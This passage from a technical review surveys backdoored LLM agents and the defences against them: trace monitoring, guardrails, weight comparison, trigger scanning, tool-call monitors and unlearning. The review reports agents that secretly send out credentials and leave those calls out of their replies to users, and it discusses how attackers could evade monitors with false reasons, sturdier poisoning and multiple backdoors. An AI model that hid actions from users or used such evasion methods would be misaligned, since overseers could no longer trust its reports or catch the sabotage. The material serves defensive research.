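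Syros and colleagues conclude that, with their training method, the model has to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning for the backdoor to work on unfamiliar projects, but their experiment tests this only indirectly. They changed the training data, and their measures of success do not include how often the models mentioned the trigger when carrying out the payload. A model might need acknowledgements in training to learn the backdoor, but not need to write them afterwards. One could test this by deleting the acknowledgements as a model trained with them writes them, and checking whether the malicious call still follows.

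The 60.9 percent figure is the most worrying in the table for anyone who relies on reading traces, because no poisoned example taught this model to mention the trigger, and its traces therefore probably contained no warning. An attacker who knows what a victim uses an agent for could choose matching training tasks, which would make it less important for the backdoor to work on other tasks.

The comparison gives no false-trigger rate for this version of the model, so the model may have learned to react partly to features of the familiar tasks instead of the trigger. Its 60.9 percent success rate is also imprecise. All the success rates on familiar tasks fit a test of 64 runs. If that was the test size, the model succeeded in 39 runs, and the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

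### Reading the trace as a safeguard

The backdoors that worked on unfamiliar projects needed acknowledgement in training, which could make them easier to detect. If the models write the same acknowledgement at run time, even a simple search of the trace might find it. The search has to happen before the harness executes the call, because reading the trace afterwards would not restore deleted files. This is possible in principle, since the first acknowledgement comes before the call.

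The experiment compared only reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger with reasoning that did not. An attacker could also train the model to write a false reason, for example that the project's setup requires the extra command. This would still connect the trigger to the command and give the model a reason to run it, but a monitor searching for talk of triggers would miss it. It is unknown whether a false reason would work as well as an open acknowledgement on unfamiliar projects, and this is probably the most useful variation to test next.

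Syros and colleagues expect that attackers could remove the warning. They cite *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring through Model Poisoning* (Severi, Mirza and colleagues, 2026), in which models trained in stages produced the attacker's output after reasoning that looked completely benign. They also suggest that larger models may more easily learn a backdoor without written acknowledgement. Their own results on familiar tasks fit this, since the 9B model did far better than the 4B model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A backdoor may therefore work in a larger model without the written steps it depends on in a small one.

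Comparing the reasoning with the action could catch some backdoors that leave the reasoning clean. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) proposes such a check for agents, along with a comparison between the whole run and the user's request. How much a passed check should reassure a user depends on its error rates. If it catches a share $d$ of corrupted runs and wrongly flags a share $f$ of normal ones, then a run that passes changes the odds of corruption by the factor

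$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

With the 49 percent average from the MirageBackdoor tests and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the factor is 0.54, so passing the check cuts the odds by slightly less than half. With the 6 percent from school arithmetic, the factor is 0.99, so passing barely changes the odds.

Zeng and colleagues report that false alarms are not negligible. If one run in 1,000 is corrupted, the same assumed rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every attack caught. A harness could reduce the number of false alarms by running the check only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data to a new address. This would not help with the translation agent, whose thoughts, actions and answer all agree with one another and with the user's request.

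## Tests of detection and removal

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, the finished weights, or the agent's behaviour during tests and real use. A company that records its own training data can check it before training starts. Someone who downloads a finished model can usually examine only the weights and the agent's behaviour.

### Screening the training data

Boisvert and colleagues checked their poisoned data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught, then the share of clean examples it wrongly flagged.

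| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Poisoned environment, WebArena | Poisoned environment, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

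No guardrail caught more than 8 percent of the directly poisoned examples, and the one that caught the most flagged a larger share of the clean ones. It flagged addresses and card numbers, which appear throughout τ-Bench's customer-service tasks, both clean and poisoned.

AprielGuard did much better on the web data from the poisoned environment, probably because those pages contain the attacker's explicit instruction. Boisvert and colleagues report that Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught even less than before, apparently because the same instruction worked as a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to disregard its rules.

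Even AprielGuard would have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples in the data. That falls between the smallest number that had any effect in the direct attack and the number that gave near-certain success, so it is unclear how well the attack would work. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 158 of 200 poisoned runs would remain after filtering with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is more than the 100 that were enough in the direct attack. But they count a run as caught only if the guardrail flagged the right message. Discarding every flagged run would probably remove more of the poisoned runs, but it would also remove half of the clean data.

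### Comparing the weights with a clean model

The detection method Watch the Weights takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and reduces it to a few main directions. It then measures how strongly each new task activates the model along these directions and flags any task whose activation falls outside the range seen on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on models that already had a backdoor when the developer received them.

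The method caught every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97 percent of benign tasks on τ-Bench and 100 percent on WebArena. A program that flagged everything would have done just as well on WebArena. On τ-Bench, a flag raises the odds that a task is malicious by only about 3 percent.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the clean data they used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, this data was mostly general tool-calling examples, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. This explanation fits WebArena less well, because its clean data was 10,000 examples from WebArena's own sites.

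Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, compared weights in a different way, using their own backdoor. They trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters that handled software tasks normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents added a second tool call to the one the user needed, sending the user's credentials to the attacker in at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests.

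The researchers measured how far each backdoored agent's weights had moved from those of the original model, and did the same for a copy trained only on the clean half of the data. The smaller agent's weights had moved 2.2 times as far as its clean copy's, and the larger agent's 1.5 times as far. The gap remained when they compared models after equal numbers of training steps.

The clean 8-billion-parameter copy had moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter agent, so no fixed distance marks a model as suspicious. The defender therefore needs a clean copy trained by the same recipe. A site that hosts models might be able to produce one, but an ordinary user could not. An attacker can also misstate the recipe. The experiment had only one clean copy of each size, so it doesn't show how much clean copies differ from one another.

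### Recovering the trigger

A defender who can find the trigger can test for the payload directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that searches for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so fragments of those examples appear in text the model generates. The scanner collects such text, extracts recurring strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger is recognisable because, according to The Hacker News (2026), the model's attention concentrates on it in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes much less random. The scanner needs no further training and no advance knowledge of the trigger or payload.

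AI News reports that the detection method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. According to Matsuoka, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The reconstruction does not have to be exact, because a variation on the trigger can sometimes activate the backdoor too.

The method works best on fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only rank strings that the first step finds.

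Triggers may be even harder to find in agents. If the trigger is a date, a list of available tools or a picture on a screen, there may be no recurring string to find. A brand name or a notice in a tool result would leave such a string, but a model does not normally learn to write the text it observes. It does learn to write the payload and any thought that mentions the trigger, so searching for these might work better.

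Changes in the model's output may also be less obvious in an agent. Feng and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the trigger. Fernandez Arias and colleagues explain that this method works poorly for agents, because the many ordinary reasoning steps around the malicious one make the difference harder to detect.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the malicious action and wants to find the circumstances that cause it. In toy backdoors, they recovered triggers that were situations rather than strings by studying the model's internal workings, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger.

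A defender may not need to find the trigger if they can tell when the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes detected impending misbehavior in models with a known type of backdoor, scoring above 99 percent on a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks a malicious case above a normal one. Some probes worked without any examples of the hidden trigger. An attacker who knew about a probe could train the backdoor to evade it, and the same probe might not work on a different family of models.

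### Testing for an unknown trigger

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times with the trigger present and never sees the payload. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of producing it, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

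Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n=300$ clean results, the payload could still appear in about 1 percent of triggered runs. The rule also applies to detectors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could still be about 20 percent.

The 300 runs test the agent's response to the trigger only if they contain it. Suppose the trigger appears in one ordinary run in 1,000, and the agent always carries out the payload when it does. There is a 74 percent chance that the trigger never appears in 300 ordinary runs, in which case the agent would pass the test. Ordinary runs can put a limit on how often the payload appears in ordinary use, but not on how often it appears when the trigger is present.

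The runs also have to be independent. With the coding agents that Syros and colleagues built, success varied so much between projects that a tester who did all 300 runs on one project would have learned little about the others.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can vary the conditions that might contain it. Trying 10 dates, 20 locations and 10 languages one at a time, with 300 runs each, would take 12,000 runs. If the trigger combined a date, a location and a language, testing all 2,000 combinations would take 600,000 runs.

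#### Benchmarks and high-temperature sampling

Standard benchmarks, like ordinary test runs, can miss a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on 18 benchmarks, including four on safety and truthfulness, and could not tell the backdoored models from the clean copies. The backdoored models did better than the clean copies on one safety benchmark.

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word, exposed the backdoor without its trigger. With this randomness switched off, the backdoored agents made the malicious call in at most 0.6 percent of requests without the trigger. At a very high temperature, they made it in 2 to 4 percent. The clean copies never made it in 12,000 trials. Training had taught the backdoored agents not to make the call when the date was wrong, and added randomness sometimes overcame that training.

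At a leak rate of 2 percent, about 150 trials would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the call at least once. The researchers could recognise the call because they had written it, but a defender would need another way to identify it. The fast classifier that Pallakonda and colleagues built for tool calls wrongly flags 16 percent of legitimate ones, far above the 2 percent leak rate. Looking for an unexplained destination that keeps recurring might work better.

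The same study suggests that some attackers will reveal their backdoors by using too much poisoned data, because the agent then misbehaves even without the trigger. In 161 training runs with different amounts of data, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared in at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples were more numerous.

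A developer who accidentally trains on poisoned data cannot rely on the training records to reveal it. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the final loss was almost identical, but the attack success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

### Comparing the request, the thoughts and the actions

ReAgent, the defence in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, makes two checks while the agent is in use. At each step, it checks whether the action fits the thought before it. At the end of the task, it has the model reconstruct the user's request from the agent's thoughts alone, then compares it with the real request. The first check may catch a malicious action that the thoughts don't mention. If the thoughts do mention it, the reconstructed request may differ from the real one.

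The researchers tested ReAgent on agents built from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The table gives the range across the three models. An attack counts as successful if the payload escapes detection.

| Task | Attack success, payload in action only | Attack success, payload in thoughts too | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
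| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

Three older defences left attack success rates of at least 46 percent in every case. One of them rephrases the user's request to try to remove the trigger. This can't work when the trigger is part of what the user wants, such as the word "sneaker", because removing it would change the request.

ReAgent had the most false alarms on shopping tasks, where it also has a basic difficulty. The backdoored agent buys a particular brand of sneakers for a customer who asked for sneakers, so its thoughts and action can agree with each other and with the request. ReAgent often caught this because the reconstructed request named the brand and the real one did not. But an agent without a backdoor that chose the same brand on its merits could fail the check for the same reason.

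The second comparison also comes too late to prevent harm, unless the harness holds back deletions and purchases until the check has finished. The backdoored model does the checking, so an attacker could try to train it to approve the payload. The experiments don't test this. All the triggers were in the user's request. Neither check depends on where the trigger is, so ReAgent might work just as well when the trigger arrives on a web page, but this too needs testing.

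#### Using a separate model as the judge

Boisvert and colleagues used three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agent's actions. Their results varied enormously.

| Judge | WebArena, attacks caught | WebArena, false alarms | τ-Bench, attacks caught | τ-Bench, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

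On WebArena, the two smaller models were good judges, but the full GPT-5 missed most attacks. On τ-Bench, every judge performed poorly, and GPT-5 mini flagged most benign behaviour while missing every attack. The τ-Bench figures may come from very few cases, since the paper's detection rates of 87.5 and 23.08 percent would fit 7 of 8 and 3 of 13 attacks.

The ranking of the judges is hard to explain, but the difference between the benchmarks makes sense. An agent browsing a shop's back office rarely has a reason to send the user's goal to an outside server. A customer-service agent handles names, addresses and payment details in nearly every task, so a tool call that passes them on looks much like the rest of its work. To tell a malicious call from a legitimate one, a judge needs the customer's request and a record of the agent's earlier actions.

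### Watching tool calls

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before the harness executes it. A small classifier takes about 4 milliseconds to label the call safe, suspicious or critical. Critical calls then go to a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor needs no access to the agent's weights.

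The test covered 10,007 calls. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35 percent of legitimate ones. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters kept detection at 100 percent and cut false alarms to 1.73 percent, but added an average of about half a second per call. A smaller judge had fewer false alarms but cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged.

Every malicious call in the test contained the same payload, so the result shows only that the monitor can recognise one particular credential theft across thousands of different conversations. It doesn't show that the monitor can recognise malicious calls in general. Uploading credentials to an unfamiliar address is also obviously suspicious. A biased purchase, or customer data sent through a normal business tool, would be a harder test.

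If false alarms are independent, a session with 50 legitimate calls would have a 58 percent chance of at least one. Users who see false alarms this often may start to approve calls without reading them.

Inspecting calls is still far more informative than reading the agent's replies. With randomness switched off, the backdoored agents never mentioned the extra call to the user. Training caused this omission, because the original model mentioned the upload in over 90 percent of its replies when the researchers put the same call and its result in its context. The agents learned to leave the call out without being rewarded for secrecy, because the researchers had made each poisoned example by adding a call to a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged.

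### Payloads split across several agents

A monitor that judges one call at a time may miss a payload split across several steps. Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied such an attack on a system in which a manager agent divides a task among several other agents. Poisoned tools add encrypted fragments of a program to their results. After the agents finish, a separate component that the attacker controls collects the fragments, assembles the program and runs it.

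Their detector reads each run while it is in progress. It flagged 99.5 percent of the 428 successful attacks, at a median of twelve steps before the end. Since the program can execute only after the agents finish, there was nearly always time to stop it. The false-alarm rate was about 1 percent on runs without any fragments. It was 28 percent on all runs in which the attack did not succeed, but most of these alarms came from runs with fragments that never became a working program, which a defender would probably also want to know about.

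The detector succeeded in large part because the encrypted fragments are long and look random. A detector given only the latest tool result caught nearly as many attacks as one given the whole run. In a further test, the fragments were rewritten as ordinary English words and the detector was given no information about length. At about the same false-alarm rate, it caught 44 percent of attacks with the whole run and 30 percent with only the latest result. A version trained on one set of tools could also fail completely on another.

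This attack doesn't change the models' weights, so the results don't apply to a trained backdoor. Fernandez Arias and colleagues note that a fine-tuned backdoor may leave no statistical trace of this kind. The attack that Dai and colleagues spread over five sessions, for example, plants no encrypted text. To detect it, a monitor would have to connect a note in one session with a network request in another.

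### Limiting harm without finding the trigger

A harness can block a tool call whatever caused the model to make it. If a coding agent has no network access, it can't send the user's commands to an attacker, whether the cause is a string in a file name, a date, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Restricting permissions therefore doesn't require finding the trigger, which is the hardest part of the problem because the trigger could be almost anything.

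Restrictions on what an agent can do only limit the attacker's options. Boisvert and colleagues point out that if outbound network access is restricted, an attacker could choose a different payload, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing documents through an approved service. An agent can also misuse a permission that it needs for its work. A spending limit would cap the loss from a biased purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying the promoted product. The agent must also be unable to change the restrictions, since an agent that can edit the harness's settings could remove them.

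Asking the user to confirm an action works in a similar way. The user doesn't need to recognise the trigger, only to notice that they never asked for the action, such as sending a file to a particular address. They must see every call itself, because the agent's description may leave out the malicious one. The agents in *SilentCall* made the malicious call alongside the requested one 95 to 97 percent of the time, so a user who approved both together could easily overlook it. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps doing good work. If the trigger is rare, users have plenty of time to switch before the backdoor activates.

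### Why clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Wang and colleagues tried this in *BadAgent*, and their backdoors survived. Boisvert and colleagues tested the method under more favorable conditions. On WebArena, they retrained the backdoored agent on the dataset they had originally poisoned, without the malicious examples, and the attack still succeeded every time. On τ-Bench, they used up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack's success rate stayed above 90 percent. The agents at first became better at their normal tasks, which a developer could easily take as a sign that the training had removed the backdoor.

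*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* includes a similar test, in which the attack still succeeded 93 percent of the time after three rounds of training a backdoored database agent on 3,000 ordinary conversations.

The training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training never penalises the payload. The same is true of the clean post-training by Hu and colleagues and the reinforcement learning in *Kerkoporta*. The payload disappears only if training happens to disturb the weights that produce it. A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to behave normally when it appears.

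### Installing a known backdoor and unlearning it

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way around this problem. The defender adds a second backdoor with a trigger they have chosen, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers were the user's location, their network address, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. The known and unknown backdoors never shared a trigger or payload, since a real defender would not know either one for an unknown backdoor.

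Adding the known backdoor was often enough to change the unknown one. These were the results before any unlearning:

| Outcome | What the unknown trigger did afterwards | Pairs of backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Almost never caused the original payload, and the model rarely recognised it | 56 |
| Rerouted | The model still recognised it but almost never carried out the original payload | 19 |
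| Partial | Had an effect between erasure and persistence | 10 |
| Persistent | Still caused the original payload in at least half of triggered runs | 15 |

The table covers the 100 experiments in which the known backdoor installed successfully, so each count is also a percentage. The paper's summary gives the erasure rate as about 56 percent "across 115 experiments", but that total includes 15 in which the known backdoor failed to install. Erasure comes to 49 percent of all 115 attempts. The 56 percent figure is more useful to a defender, who can check whether the known backdoor has installed and try again if it hasn't.

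#### What rerouting means

The training examples taught the model to write a fixed phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from the payload. A rerouted model still wrote the phrase but did not carry out the original payload.

The name suggests that the unknown trigger now causes the known backdoor's payload. In 8 of the 19 cases, it did so at least half of the time. In the other 11 it did so less often, so "recognised but disconnected" would describe many of them better. Huang and colleagues also found that in some of the erased cases, the phrase had disappeared but the unknown trigger still caused the known backdoor's payload. A defender should therefore give the known backdoor a harmless payload, because an unknown trigger may end up causing it.

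The original payload never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two backdoors share a link between recognising a type of trigger and carrying out a task, and that the second backdoor overwrites this link. But they used the same recognition phrase for all triggers of a given type. A real attacker would not use the defender's phrase, so the pattern may be weaker in practice.

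#### Results after unlearning

Removing the known backdoor eliminated nearly all the unknown ones that had survived the first step. In one method, the model learned to ignore the trigger and complete the user's task. The unknown backdoor's success rate then fell below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs, while normal task success dropped by only about 4 percentage points. In the other method, the model learned to say that it had recognised the trigger and refuse the hidden task, and the backdoor's success rate fell below 5 percent in 14 of 18 runs. Many of the models in these 40 runs no longer had a persistent backdoor before unlearning began, so the figures overstate how often unlearning removes a strong one.

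Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding a known one erased only 28 of the 78 originally planted. Unlearning still removed 19 of 21 in one test. In another, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly, which also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. One surviving backdoor still transferred money in every triggered run.

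The way the attacker writes the poisoned examples also seems to affect whether a backdoor survives removal. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and trained them again with examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding a known backdoor erased four of the five. An attacker could run the same comparison and keep the more durable version.

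The contrast with clean fine-tuning comes from separate studies with different models, triggers and training settings. A direct test would give copies of one backdoored model equal amounts of further training, with and without the known backdoor. These experiments also put their triggers in the system prompt or the user's request, never in a tool result, so it is not yet known whether the method removes a backdoor triggered by what the agent observes.

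### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

When the model learned to refuse the hidden task, it almost entirely stopped carrying out the known payload but still recognised the known trigger every time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it in models trained to switch from English to French or German after a certain sequence. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch.

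If an internal scan shows that a model has recognised something unusual, the model will not necessarily act on it. A model that no longer acts on its trigger may also still contain part of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that one agent, after unlearning, behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger still showed up in its intermediate layers. Such a model might need only a little further training to connect the trigger to a payload again. Comparing how many poisoned examples this takes with the number needed for a model that never had the backdoor would show how much risk the remaining traces pose.

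The researchers could confirm that a backdoor was gone because they had planted it and knew its trigger. A defender who follows the same procedure can test whether the known backdoor is gone, but can't test the unknown one because they have no runs in which its trigger appears.
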